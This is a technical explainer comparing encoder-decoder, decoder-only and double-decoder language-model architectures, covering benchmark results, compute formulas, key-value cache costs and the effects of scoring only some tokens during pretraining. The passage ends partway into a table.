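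After instruction tuning, RedLLM outscores DecLLM at roughly equal pretraining compute. The 2B RedLLM scores 50.2 zero-shot and 51.3 few-shot, compared with 43.7 and 41.6 for the 1B DecLLM. The 8B RedLLM leads the 4B DecLLM by 5.1 points zero-shot and 4.1 few-shot. DecLLM led in both pairs before tuning. RedLLM has about twice as many parameters as DecLLM in each pair, as in the BigScience comparison.

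### How much comes from bidirectional attention

Zhang and colleagues tuned a second version of each DecLLM with bidirectional attention over the input, to isolate the effect of RedLLM's bidirectional encoder. Pretraining had used causal attention, so the model had to learn to use later tokens during tuning.

Bidirectional attention over the input improved DecLLM's scores in nine of the ten comparisons, adding 4.1 points zero-shot and 3.0 few-shot on average. The bidirectional DecLLM also beat the RedLLM of the same size in nine of ten. A model therefore doesn't need a second stack to get RedLLM's advantage over the causal DecLLM of the same size if it reads the input bidirectionally.

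The encoder looks more useful when compute is equal. The 2B RedLLM scores about the same as the 1B bidirectional DecLLM zero-shot (50.2 and 50.1) and 3.2 points higher few-shot. The 8B RedLLM beats the 4B bidirectional DecLLM by 1.6 points zero-shot and 5.4 points few-shot. So the encoder may help only because it lets a model have more parameters for the same compute.

BigScience found almost no benefit from switching a causal model to a bidirectional prefix only for fine-tuning. The length of the tuning might explain the difference. BigScience tuned on 13 billion tokens, and the 195 million FLAN examples contain more than that unless they average fewer than 67 tokens each. A model pretrained only with causal attention may need a lot of training with a bidirectional mask before it benefits from the change.

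### Did the pretraining scores understate RedLLM?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that most of DecLLM's lead before tuning came from the closer match between its pretraining objective and the tests, not from greater capability. The zero-shot results support this. The 8B RedLLM and the 4B DecLLM had similar perplexity after pretraining, but RedLLM scored 8 points lower before tuning and 5 points higher afterwards. Worked examples raised the 8B RedLLM's score by 15 points before tuning but by less than 2 afterwards, as one would expect if the untuned model could do many of the tasks but often failed to recognise them from the prompt.

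However, the conjecture doesn't explain the perplexity gap at equal size, because DecLLM did better even when tested in RedLLM's own training format. Tuning also teaches new skills, in addition to bringing out old ones. FLAN includes training examples for several of the 13 test tasks, such as ANLI and BoolQ, so the tuned scores partly measure how well a model learns a task from many examples.

Results on individual tasks suggest that the two families have different strengths. RedLLM is far ahead on ANLI, a test of judging whether a statement follows from a passage, and DecLLM is ahead on ARC, a set of school science questions. Bidirectional reading should help more with tasks like ANLI, where the answer depends on comparing two texts in the prompt. A short tuning run on tasks unlike the tests would show more clearly how much ability RedLLM had before tuning, but the study doesn't include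 one.

### Turning a trained Gemma into an encoder-decoder

If the advantage of an encoder appears mainly after tuning, a laboratory could pretrain a decoder-only model and add the encoder later. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, tried this with Google's Gemma 2 models. The resulting family, T5Gemma, takes its parameters from finished decoder-only models:

1. The encoder starts as a full copy of a trained Gemma 2 model, with bidirectional attention in place of the causal mask.
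2. The decoder starts with the self-attention and feed-forward weights of a trained Gemma 2 model, copied layer by layer.
3. Gemma 2 has no cross-attention. If the two stacks have the same dimensions, the new cross-attention layers start as copies of the decoder's self-attention. Otherwise they start from scratch, and the team trains them alone for 1,000 steps while the rest of the model stays frozen.
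4. The team then continues pretraining the whole model on up to 2 trillion tokens, with separate inputs and outputs.
5. Instruction tuning follows, and for the larger models reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer.

The third step differs for uneven pairs because the 2B decoder's self-attention weights don't fit the output of a 9B encoder. The 9B model represents each token with 3,584 numbers and the 2B model with 2,304. In a preliminary test on two tasks, the 1,000-step warm-up gave an average score of 62.5. Skipping it gave 61.8, and extending it to 5,000 steps gave 60.2.

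Models with two equal stacks matched the original Gemma 2 after only tens of billions of tokens of adaptation, so most of their ability comes from causal language modelling in a decoder-only model. Their success is therefore weak evidence about which architecture learns more from a given pretraining budget. A fair count should include the compute used to train Gemma. For the 2B pair, adaptation on the full 2 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOPs by the two-stack estimate. Google trained Gemma 2 2B itself on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about the same amount by the 6ND rule.

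### Prefix language modelling or UL2

The T5Gemma paper compares two objectives for continued pretraining, prefix language modelling on passages split in half and the UL2 mixture. After instruction tuning, prefix language modelling scored higher on general benchmarks, with 46.4 against 42.4 for the pair with 2 billion parameters in each stack (2B-2B) and 62.9 against 61.5 for 9B-9B. UL2 usually did better on SuperGLUE, where the researchers fine-tuned the encoder's output for classification. The tuned 2B-2B scored 90.5 on SuperGLUE with UL2 and 88.3 with prefix language modelling.

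The comparison was uneven because the prefix models also learned from a stronger model's stored predictions, a technique called distillation, and the UL2 models did not. For T5Gemma 2, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues also tested UL2 with distillation. With 1 billion parameters in each stack, plain UL2 scored 39.8 before instruction tuning, 0.4 points below UL2 with distillation and a point above prefix language modelling with distillation. Distillation added little to UL2, so the team chose plain UL2 and avoided the overhead of loading the stored predictions.

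These results don't necessarily conflict, because the T5Gemma 2 test covers only pretrained models. UL2 was also slightly ahead for the first 2B-2B model before tuning (50.1 to 49.7), and prefix language modelling scored higher only after tuning. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues tried to combine the two objectives by averaging the weights of a prefix model and a UL2 model, but the results were similar or much worse. Switching from UL2 to prefix language modelling for the last 10 percent of training improved scores after instruction tuning but lowered the other scores.

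### Scores against Gemma

The T5Gemma paper also includes encoder-decoders trained from scratch on 8 trillion tokens. The table compares them with decoder-only models and with adapted encoder-decoders. Both kinds of encoder-decoder use prefix language modelling. Each has two stacks of the size shown, so it has twice the parameters of the decoder-only model but needs about the same compute per token. The pretrained and tuned averages cover different tasks.

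| Size of a stack | Decoder-only, pretrained | Adapted, pretrained | From scratch, pretrained | Decoder-only, tuned | Adapted, tuned | From scratch, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15M | 23.4 | 22.8 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 57M | 26.7 | 26.9 | 28.1 | 9.8 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 205M | 32.3 | 31.6 | 30.9 | 12.9 | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| 780M | 39.7 | 39.5 | 37.7 | 23.5 | 30.7 | 28.8 |
| 2B | 47.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 43.9 |
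| 9B | 61.7 | 63.1 | – | 59.6 | 62.9 | – |

After instruction tuning and RLHF, the adapted T5Gemma models score 46.1 and 64.5, leading the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models, which also had RLHF, by 7.1 and 4.9 points. Before tuning, they lead by less than 2 points.

Only the study's from-scratch models provide evidence about pretraining efficiency, and they follow the same pattern as RedLLM. Before tuning, they score higher than the decoder-only models at the two smallest sizes and lower at the other three, but after tuning they score higher at all five. At 2B, the from-scratch encoder-decoder used about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, four times as much compute as Gemma 2 2B, and still had a slightly lower pretrained score.

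The researchers also trained Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens, which gave it the same 8 trillion tokens and roughly the same compute as the from-scratch encoder-decoder. Its pretrained score rose to 48.6, against 47.1 for the encoder-decoder. The comparison is rough because Gemma was trained in two separate runs, but the result is consistent with DecLLM's lead in compute-optimal pretraining. The paper gives no tuned score for the longer-trained Gemma, so some of the encoder-decoders' lead after tuning could come from extra training.

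Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues used the same experiment to argue that extra training cannot explain the benefit of adaptation, since the adapted 2B-2B model scored 49.7 with fewer additional tokens. This argument is reasonable for the pretrained score, but the doubled parameter count could still explain the benefit.

Another control kept the encoder's attention causal. With this change, the 2B-2B model scored 45.6 before instruction tuning and 41.7 after, which is 4.1 and 4.7 points lower than with bidirectional attention. It was worse than Gemma 2 2B before tuning but still 2.7 points better afterwards. Bidirectional attention therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the adapted model's 7.4-point lead after tuning. The rest could come from the second stack, its extra parameters or the continued training. This result is consistent with that of the bidirectional DecLLM, which overtook RedLLM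 through a change of mask alone.

Adaptation raises some pretrained scores and lowers others. At 2B, the score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, falls from 60.1 to 51.2. The score on DROP, which asks questions about a passage, rises from 53.3 to 61.4, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises from 23.7 to 41.7. The 9B model shows a similar pattern, but its TriviaQA score falls only from 76.6 to 75.2. RedLLM's strength on ANLI and weakness on ARC also suggest better use of the prompt and weaker recall of facts.

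### A large encoder with a small decoder

Adaptation also makes it easy to combine models of different sizes. T5Gemma 9B-2B, which has a 9-billion-parameter encoder and a 2-billion-parameter decoder, scored 50.6 after RLHF, against 46.1 for 2B-2B and 64.5 for 9B-9B. The small decoder generates all the output token by token, and Google's release post, *T5Gemma* (Zhang, Suganthan and Hora, 2025), reports that the model's latency on GSM8K is nearly identical to that of Gemma 2 2B.

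The larger encoder helps most on tasks that require knowledge or reading comprehension. Before tuning, it raises the TriviaQA score from 51.2 to 66.2 and the MMLU score from 46.8 to 60.3. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on MATH-500, the 9B-2B model does no better than 2B-2B. Decoder size seems to limit performance on tasks that require a long chain of reasoning in the output.

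Elfeki, Liu and Voegele (2025) also favour a deep encoder in *Return of the Encoder*, based on 330-million-parameter models they trained from scratch. After fine-tuning on four tasks, a model with 32 encoder and 12 decoder layers scored 0.54 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. Reversing the split gave 0.52, and a decoder-only model scored 0.49. Before fine-tuning, all the models scored at chance level on MMLU, so that test could not have revealed a difference.

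### T5Gemma 2

T5Gemma 2 applies the same method to Gemma 3 and adds image input. To save parameters, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues use one vocabulary table for both stacks and merge the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one step with shared weights. Sharing the vocabulary table cut the parameter count by 10.5 percent and lowered performance by 0.1 points, while merging attention cut the count by 6.5 percent and lowered performance by 0.3 points. Merged attention also simplifies the conversion, because the decoder no longer needs separate cross-attention weights. The table compares the largest T5Gemma 2, with 4 billion parameters in each stack, with Gemma 3 4B.

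| Benchmarks | Gemma 3, pretrained | T5Gemma 2, pretrained | Gemma 3, tuned | T5Gemma 2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (with factual knowledge before tuning) | 62.4 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| Science, mathematics and code | 32.8 | 33.2 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Multilingual | 49.6 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 53.0 |
| Images | 58.5 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| Long texts | 50.7 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 62.5 |

Outside long texts, T5Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 score close to each other before tuning, and T5Gemma 2 leads by 2 to 3.5 points afterwards. This lead is more impressive because Gemma 3 was tuned more thoroughly, including with reinforcement learning, while T5Gemma 2 had only light distillation. T5Gemma 2's extra parameters and pretraining could still explain part of the lead. The long-text average doesn't show one reversal on the 128,000-token version of RULER, where tuning lowers T5Gemma 2's score from 57.6 to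 39.5, below Gemma 3's 46.9.

### The cost of answering one request

A language model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, then generates the answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, it keeps a key-value cache, which stores the vectors used when later tokens attend to earlier ones.

An encoder-decoder uses less compute than a decoder-only model with the same number of parameters, both to read the input and to generate the output. In the 8B RedLLM, each input or output token passes through about 4.2 billion parameters, compared with 8.6 billion in DecLLM. A request with 2,048 input tokens and 512 output tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^13 FLOPs with RedLLM and 4.4 × 10^13 with DecLLM, excluding the attention comparisons between tokens. Zhang and colleagues also measured higher inference throughput for RedLLM. After instruction tuning, it had nearly the best quality at every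 level of inference compute, even compared with the bidirectional DecLLM.

A shallow decoder increases the encoder-decoder model's speed advantage. Elfeki and colleagues report 47 percent lower delay before the first token and 4.7 times the throughput of decoder-only models on small devices. In their 330-million-parameter design, each generated token passes through 12 decoder layers, compared with 48 in the decoder-only model.

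Cache size depends mainly on the number of decoder layers. The 8B DecLLM stores two vectors of 4,096 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 0.52 MB per token, or 1.34 GB for the request above. RedLLM stores the same amount per layer, but its decoder has 14 layers, so its cache takes up 0.59 GB. The encoder's own vectors can be discarded once it has finished.

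Elfeki and colleagues go further and say encoder-decoders need no key-value cache for the input. That would require the decoder to recompute its cross-attention vectors for every new token, which takes a lot of compute. With inputs of 4,096 tokens, they measured a memory saving of only 11 to 16 percent.

On long inputs, an encoder-decoder can need a larger cache than a decoder-only model. Gemma 3 saves memory by restricting attention in five out of six layers to nearby tokens. In T5Gemma 2, every decoder layer attends to the whole input, so its cache could approach six times the size of Gemma 3's. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues tried limiting cross-attention to one layer in six, but this lowered the average score by 1.3 points. Compressing the input before the decoder processes it, as in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, makes peak memory grow more slowly with input length.

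### Why conversations favour causal attention

Chat applications send the model the whole conversation again with every new message, but a causal model can reuse its cached vectors for the earlier text. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues from this that different users could share the cache for a document. *SwiftCache* (2026) describes such prefix caching as common both for continuing a conversation and for serving many requests that begin with the same instructions.

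A bidirectional encoder can't reuse the vectors it computed for earlier text, because adding new text changes them. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) explains the same problem for other bidirectional Transformers. In *PATTON* (2026), a study of hardware for chat services, about 90 percent of prompt processing was spent on text that the system could have reused when prefix caching was off.

A simple calculation shows how the cost grows. Suppose a conversation has T exchanges, each with a message of m tokens and a reply of r tokens. A causal model with N parameters processes every token once, for a total of

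2N × T(m + r)

An encoder-decoder of the same size puts each token through N/2 parameters. However, at exchange number k its encoder has to read all k − 1 earlier exchanges again, along with the new message. Adding this up over the conversation gives

2(N/2) × T(m + r) × (T + 1)/2

The encoder-decoder therefore uses (T + 1)/4 times as much compute as the causal model, whatever the lengths of the messages and replies. That is half as much for a single exchange, the same for three, 2.75 times as much for ten and about 25 times as much for a hundred. The bidirectional DecLLM scores better than the causal version, but if it reads the whole conversation in both directions, it uses (T + 1)/2 times as much compute, twice as much as the encoder-decoder.

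An encoder-decoder can reuse its encoder's output as long as the entire input stays the same. A service could encode a document once and send each question to the decoder, but the encoder would then process the document without the question. This matters more in some cases than in others. Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, trained T5Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 to discard most of the tokens that represent an image. Only T5Gemma 2 could use the question to choose which tokens to discard. After discarding 80 percent of the image tokens, both models kept at least 90 percent of their accuracy on two tasks that involve reading charts and text in images.

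A newer Google release keeps the cache by making the encoder causal. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) describes an encoder-decoder that uses the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. The encoder reads the conversation causally, so the model can add new text to the cache without reprocessing the old. The decoder attends bidirectionally within a block of 256 tokens and refines them all at once instead of writing them in order. The team started from Gemma 4, a decoder-only mixture-of-experts model, so this is another conversion and not a test of pretraining from scratch. More conventional encoder-decoders "remain largely confined to the T5 family", according to *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026).

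### Compute over a model's lifetime

Answering requests can take more compute than training if a model is widely used. For the 8B RedLLM and DecLLM, inference would match pretraining compute after about 2 billion requests each, with 2,048 input and 512 output tokens per request. If all the requests are independent, RedLLM uses about half as much compute as DecLLM for both pretraining and inference, and after instruction tuning it scores about the same as the causal DecLLM. Summarising documents, translating them and extracting information from them all involve independent requests.

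Long conversations reverse the result. Pretraining RedLLM takes about 4.4 × 10^22 fewer FLOPs than pretraining DecLLM. But a conversation of ten exchanges, with 80-token messages and 120-token replies, takes about 9.3 × 10^13 FLOPs with RedLLM and 3.4 × 10^13 with DecLLM, assuming that DecLLM's cache survives between messages. After about 750 million such conversations, DecLLM has used less compute in total.

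In practice, the break-even point also depends on the hardware. Rereading a conversation uses a chip efficiently because the tokens are processed in parallel, while generating text one token at a time often leaves much of the chip idle as it waits for data from memory. RedLLM's extra FLOPs in a conversation may therefore take less time and money than the same number of FLOPs spent on generation. DecLLM also loses part of its advantage when a service runs out of memory and has to delete cached conversations and process them again.

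## Block-based double decoders: two stacks with every token scored

An ordinary encoder-decoder leaves its input tokens unscored, and its bidirectional encoder has to reprocess a conversation after every new message. In May 2026, Alexander and colleagues at Brown University proposed the block-based double decoder, which avoids both problems. Its two stacks both use causal attention, and every token of the training text counts toward the loss. Comparing it with a decoder-only model therefore comes close to measuring the effect of a second stack when the number of scored tokens is equal.

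### The block mask

The first stack, the context decoder, is an ordinary causal Transformer that reads the whole passage and outputs one vector per token. The second stack, the generation decoder, reads the same passage again, starting from the tokens themselves. A block partition cuts the passage into consecutive stretches and determines which vectors each token in the generation decoder can attend to:

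- Within its own block, a token attends to the generation decoder's vectors for itself and earlier tokens.
- In all earlier blocks, it attends to the context decoder's output.

The seven tokens in the paper's example are a start marker (BOS) and the letters A to F. The partition (0, 2, 5, 7) splits them into the blocks BOS A, B C D and E F. The grid shows the generation decoder's mask, with d for that decoder's own vectors and c for the context decoder's output.

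```
       BOS  A  B  C  D  E  F
BOS     d   -  -  -  -  -  -
A       d   d  -  -  -  -  -
B       c   c  d  -  -  -  -
C       c   c  d  d  -  -  -
D       c   c  d  d  d  -  -
E       c   c  c  c  c  d  -
F       c   c  c  c  c  d  d
```

Each row covers the same text as in an ordinary causal mask, but the context decoder represents the distant tokens and the generation decoder represents the nearby ones.

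One pass therefore trains the model on three pairs of context and response. BOS A has no context, B C D follows the context BOS A, and E F follows everything up to D. Each token enters the loss once, however the passage is partitioned. An encoder that read the whole passage bidirectionally would reveal the tokens that the generation decoder has to predict.

The context decoder doesn't have to be fully causal to prevent this. *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* (2025) uses a similar mask for models that restore hidden tokens one block at a time. Its encoder attends in both directions within each block but not to later blocks, which would also be safe here. Full causality lets a service cache and reuse earlier text. The short generation decoder cuts the key-value cache by two-thirds.

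The design also keeps sequence lengths constant. A randomly placed prefix changes the number of tokens in each stack from batch to batch, which wastes compute on padding. In the double decoder, both stacks always process the full passage, and each batch's new partition changes only the mask.

### One softmax for both kinds of attention

An attention step computes a score s_ij for each token j that token i can attend to. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

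w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

A standard encoder-decoder layer applies one softmax for self-attention and another for cross-attention. Alexander and colleagues use a single softmax over both sets of tokens. With separate steps, they would have to choose which came first, and neither order has a clear justification. The cross-attention softmax would also divide zero by zero for BOS and A, which have no earlier block.

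Their other reason is that separate softmaxes give the current block and the earlier text equal total weight, even when only one of them is useful. Suppose that for token C, exp(s) is 3 for B, 5 for C itself, and 1 each for BOS and A. A single softmax gives BOS and A a combined 20 percent of the weight. Two softmaxes would give them the same combined weight as B and C.

The two sets of tokens use different key and value matrices, and the team knew of no fast attention program that could handle both at once. It therefore computes the two results y_d and y_c separately and combines them:

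y = (Z_d × y_d + Z_c × y_c) / (Z_d + Z_c)

Here Z_d and Z_c are the sums of exp(s) over each set. The result is mathematically the same as using a single softmax. The merged attention that Zhang and colleagues used in T5Gemma 2 also has a single softmax, but it shares its matrices as well, so the small loss in quality can't be attributed to the softmax alone.

### What a training pass costs

The paper derives a formula for each architecture's training FLOPs on one passage. K is the total number of layers, d the width and T the passage length:

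Decoder-only: K(72Td² + 12T²d)

Double decoder: K(76Td² + 12T²d)

Encoder-decoder: K((52T_in + 28T_out)d² + (8T_in² + 4T_in × T_out + 4T_out²)d)

The d² terms measure the compute for the weight matrices, and the others measure the compute for comparing tokens in attention. In a decoder-only layer, the forward pass takes 8Td² for the four attention matrices and 16Td² for the feed-forward network. Training takes three times as much, or 72Td². The double decoder needs an extra key matrix and value matrix in each generation-decoder layer. These add 12Td² per layer, but only a third of the layers have them, so the total rises by 4KTd².

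For T = T_in = 2,048 and T_out = 256, the paper says that the double decoder uses 2.4 percent more compute than the decoder-only model and that the encoder-decoder uses 21 percent less. The 2.4 percent figure is correct for a width of 256. The 21 percent figure doesn't follow from the formula, which gives a saving of 26 percent at that width and at least 23 percent at any other. A T_out of 512 does give 21 percent. It is also more realistic, because with T5's settings an encoder input of 2,048 tokens goes with a decoder output of about 455, too many for 256 positions.

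The double decoder's overhead grows with width, to a limit of 5.6 percent. Keeping it that low requires an efficient implementation that does not yet exist. The team's version runs two attention operations in each generation-decoder layer. If both were counted in full, the overhead relative to the decoder-only model would be about 21 percent at a width of 256.

All three formulas leave out the output layer, which is a large omission for models this small. With 12 layers, a width of 256 and the study's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the output layer adds 37 percent to the decoder-only model's compute. An encoder-decoder needs it only for the tokens the decoder generates, so its actual saving is more than a third.

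### The three-way comparison

Alexander and colleagues trained each architecture at five sizes, from 6.25 million to 100 million parameters, and on five amounts of text, from 62.5 million to 1 billion tokens. All the text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. The table shows how the three designs differ.

| | Decoder-only | Double decoder | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in most models | 12 | 8 + 4 | 8 + fewer than 4 |
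| Attention to the context | Causal | Causal | Bidirectional |
| Pretraining objective | Causal language modelling | Causal language modelling with blocks | Span corruption |
| Share of text scored | All | All | About 15% |
| Base learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss at the largest setting, against decoder-only | – | About 0.2 nats higher | About 0.7 nats higher |

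The team tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero) separately for each architecture, which is fairer than using one setting for all. However, they tuned on models with only 0.5 million parameters and checked that the learning rates still worked at about 8 million, 16 times that size. The largest models are well outside that range.

The models' losses are comparable after a phase of prefix language modelling, which used held-out text, a low learning rate and 10 percent as many tokens as pretraining. Each batch had a random breakpoint, and only the tokens after it counted towards the loss. The two-stack models read the tokens before it, the prefix, in their first stack, while the decoder-only model read them causally.

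The decoder-only model had the lowest loss at every size and token budget, followed by the double decoder and then the encoder-decoder. At the largest setting, the double decoder's perplexity was about 22 percent higher than the decoder-only model's, and the encoder-decoder's was about twice as high.

The paper's claim that the double decoder "closely" tracks decoder-only models is generous. Under the Chinchilla formula, with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a decoder-only model of this size would see its loss rise by 0.2 nats if its compute fell by 44 percent, a compute multiple of about 1.8. The same calculation gives a multiple of about 6 for a gap of 0.7 nats. Both figures are rough because the constants come from much larger models trained on other text.

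### Was the encoder-decoder short of data?

Alexander and colleagues conclude that the encoder-decoders were limited by data rather than by parameters, citing the plot of loss against compute. For the decoder-only and double-decoder models, the curves for different sizes cross, so larger models become the better choice as compute grows. The encoder-decoder curves stay nearly parallel, and a larger model does worse than a smaller one at any given compute level. The encoder-decoders' losses were also still falling steeply with more text, while those of the smaller models in the other two families had begun to level off. The team attributes the data limit to span corruption, which scores only a small share of the tokens.

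Sparse scoring could cause a gap this large, according to the Chinchilla formula. For a model with 100 million parameters, cutting the scored tokens from 1 billion to 150 million raises the predicted loss by about 1.1 nats. The observed gap is smaller, as expected if unscored tokens still help. The formula also predicts that larger models would do worse at equal compute almost everywhere in this grid if only 15 percent of tokens counted. The encoder-decoder's lower compute matters much less, since a 21 percent cut would raise a decoder-only model's loss by only about 0.08 nats.

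However, slow adaptation to the test format would produce the same pattern. The decoder is pretrained only to fill in short missing pieces, then has to continue a text for hundreds of tokens. The other two models are trained on something very close to this throughout pretraining. In the UL2 experiments, which included no adaptation, the encoder-decoder's loss on web text was about three times as high after span corruption as after prefix language modelling.

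The adaptation phase also gets longer as the pretraining budget grows. At 32 passages per update, the runs on 62.5 million tokens had about 95 adaptation updates, and the runs on 1 billion tokens had about 1,500. So when an encoder-decoder's loss falls with more pretraining text, part of the improvement may come from the longer adaptation. At equal compute, a smaller model gets more text and therefore more adaptation, which could explain why the smaller models always do better. Giving every model the same number of adaptation steps would help separate the effect of more pretraining text from the effect of longer adaptation.

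Ten percent may be too little, since BigScience's prefix decoder needed 63 percent as many tokens to switch from span corruption to causal language modelling as a model trained from scratch. BigScience's model had one stack and was far larger, so the figure may not apply here.

Unlike the double decoder, the baseline also has a bidirectional encoder, which Zhang and colleagues found to improve T5Gemma's benchmark scores. If bidirectional reading lowers the loss here as well, the other differences must raise the encoder-decoder's loss by more than the observed gap. One of them is a shallower decoder. The team removed decoder layers to make room for the cross-attention parameters, which by parameter count would usually mean three layers in place of four.

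Training an encoder-decoder with prefix language modelling from the start, on the same text and at the same sizes, would settle most of this. The model would not have to change tasks abruptly before the test, and about half of its tokens would be scored if the breakpoint fell in the middle on average. Alexander and colleagues discuss this objective but reject it as inefficient, so their grid doesn't include it. Another useful control would be a double decoder with the loss switched off for 85 percent of its tokens, which would change only the scored fraction.

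RedLLM is the closest substitute for the missing encoder-decoder, and Zhang and colleagues found it close to DecLLM at equal compute. This suggests that the 0.7-nat gap comes mostly from span corruption and how the team tested it, not from the bidirectional encoder. RedLLM also had about as many scored tokens per FLOP as DecLLM, while the span-corruption model here had only about a fifth as many, excluding placeholders.

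RedLLM's runs were far larger, though. By the 6ND rule, the largest model in the Brown study used 6 × 10^17 FLOPs, about a thousandth of the compute for the smallest finished RedLLM. Scored tokens matter more in such short runs. For a model the size of the 8B DecLLM trained on 1.68 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula predicts that scoring only 15 percent of tokens would raise the loss by about 0.07 nats, compared with 1.1 nats in the Brown study. A model trained this way would still need almost seven times as much text to make up the difference.

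### What the remaining 0.2 nats may measure

The gap between the double decoder and the decoder-only model is easier to interpret because both models learn from every token and read causally, and the double decoder has slightly more parameters and uses slightly more compute. Alexander and colleagues believe that the 0.2-nat gap comes from separating the context from the response.

The most likely reason for this deficit is that recent text passes through too few layers. In most of the double decoders, the generation decoder has only 4 of the 12 layers, so text in the current block has passed through at most four layers when the model predicts the next token. In the final test, the current block is everything after the breakpoint, which can be hundreds of tokens. The decoder-only model processes the same tokens with up to 12 layers. Shallow processing of nearby text could also explain RedLLM's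 deficit, and this result makes that explanation more plausible because the double decoder has a deficit even though every token is scored.

Cross-attention by itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2024) split a causal model into two halves in *You Only Cache Once*. The second half accesses the text only through cross-attention to the first half's output, but each token's vector also passes from the first half into the second, so it goes through every layer. They trained this design, YOCO, at seven sizes from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens each, and its loss was comparable to an ordinary Transformer's at every size. In the double decoder, the second stack starts again from the bare tokens. Generation therefore takes little compute, since a new token has to go through only four layers, but the model loses the first stack's processing of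 the most recent text.

Some of the first stack's computation contributes nothing to the loss. In the seven-token example, no later block reads the context decoder's vectors for E and F. BOS and A receive no context from the first stack. The random partitions may also make training noisier, which the team lists as a limitation.

The gap of 0.2 nats at 100 million parameters might be smaller at several billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger RedLLM models performed better with a one-token encoder input because their decoders were more capable, and larger double decoders may benefit in the same way.

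Separating the stacks does not always increase compute. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced compute in models that generate text by restoring masked blocks. For next-token prediction, a simple way to test whether depth causes the gap would be to move layers from the context decoder to the generation decoder while keeping the total at 12. If depth is the cause, the gap should narrow as the generation decoder grows. The Brown study did not test this, because it kept the split at two to one for all its double decoders.

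## Encoders trained with masked and causal objectives

Encoders such as BERT allow a more direct test of how much computing the loss on only some tokens hurts performance. They have one stack, so researchers can change the training objective without changing the number of parameters. Most studies that do this also change the attention mask, and they mostly compare scores after fine-tuning because masked and causal losses aren't comparable.

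### ELECTRA's test of scoring every token

In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder to detect replaced tokens. A small masked language model fills in 15 percent of the tokens with its guesses, and the main model labels every token as original or replaced. If the small model changes "inviting" to "having" in "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the main model should label "having" as replaced and the other tokens as original. The researchers discard the small model after training.

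ELECTRA differs from BERT in its training task and in the share of tokens used to compute the loss, and it never shows its main model a mask symbol. To separate the effects of these differences, the ELECTRA paper trains several intermediate versions at the size of BERT-Base (110 million parameters).

| Training task | Tokens scored | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT: restore masked tokens | 15% | 82.2 |
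| Restore tokens that the small model has replaced | 15% | 82.4 |
| Detect replacements, scored only where the small model filled in a token | 15% | 82.4 |
| Name the original token at every position | All | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA: detect replacements at every position | All | 85.0 |

ELECTRA leads BERT by 2.8 points, and roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of that lead comes from computing the loss on every token. Doing so adds 1.9 points when the model is trained to name the original token and 2.6 when it is trained to detect replacements. Removing the mask symbol adds only 0.2 points.

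The extra predictions are mostly easy, because the model only has to recognise that 85 percent of the tokens are unchanged. They still help, though probably less per token. A version scored on a different random 15 percent of tokens did slightly worse than one scored on the positions that the small model had filled in.

Small ELECTRA models needed far less compute than BERT to reach similar GLUE scores. With 14 million parameters, ELECTRA scored 76.0 using an eighth of the compute that BERT used to score 75.1, and 74.1 using a sixteenth. At 335 million parameters, it matched RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, with less than a quarter of the compute. Small ELECTRA models also stayed ahead of BERT when both had trained to convergence, so faster training explains only part of the advantage.

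A yes-or-no judgement on every token doesn't substitute for predicting words in every use. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (Dervishi, Videau and LeCun, 2026) repeated the comparison, training both kinds of model on 50 billion tokens. ELECTRA scored higher on GLUE (87.8 to 86.4) but lower on MTEB (49.0 to 53.9), a benchmark of how well a single vector represents a whole text for uses such as search and clustering.

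### What sparse scoring should do to the best model size

The Chinchilla formula gives a prediction to compare with these results. The calculation in this subsection doesn't come from any of the studies. Suppose that a model scores a fraction f of its D raw tokens, that only scored tokens count as data, and that every raw token costs as much compute as before. The loss is then

L = E + A/N^α + B/(fD)^β

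and training still takes C = 6ND. If S = fD is the number of scored tokens, then 6NS = fC. The choice between parameters and scored tokens is therefore the same as for a fully scored model with a budget of only fC. It follows that sparse scoring has a compute multiple of 1/f, or 6.7 for BERT's 15 percent, whatever the values of α and β.

The best allocation also changes. For a fully scored model, the best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so replacing C with fC multiplies the best N by f^(β/(α+β)). The budget is fixed, so the best D must grow by the inverse factor, and the best ratio of raw tokens to parameters changes by

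f^(−2β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, this is 1/f, or 6.7 when 15 percent of tokens are scored. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, it is 7.0. The table shows the best allocation of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs with equal exponents, starting from 20 tokens per parameter.

| Share scored | Best size | Raw tokens | Scored tokens | Raw tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
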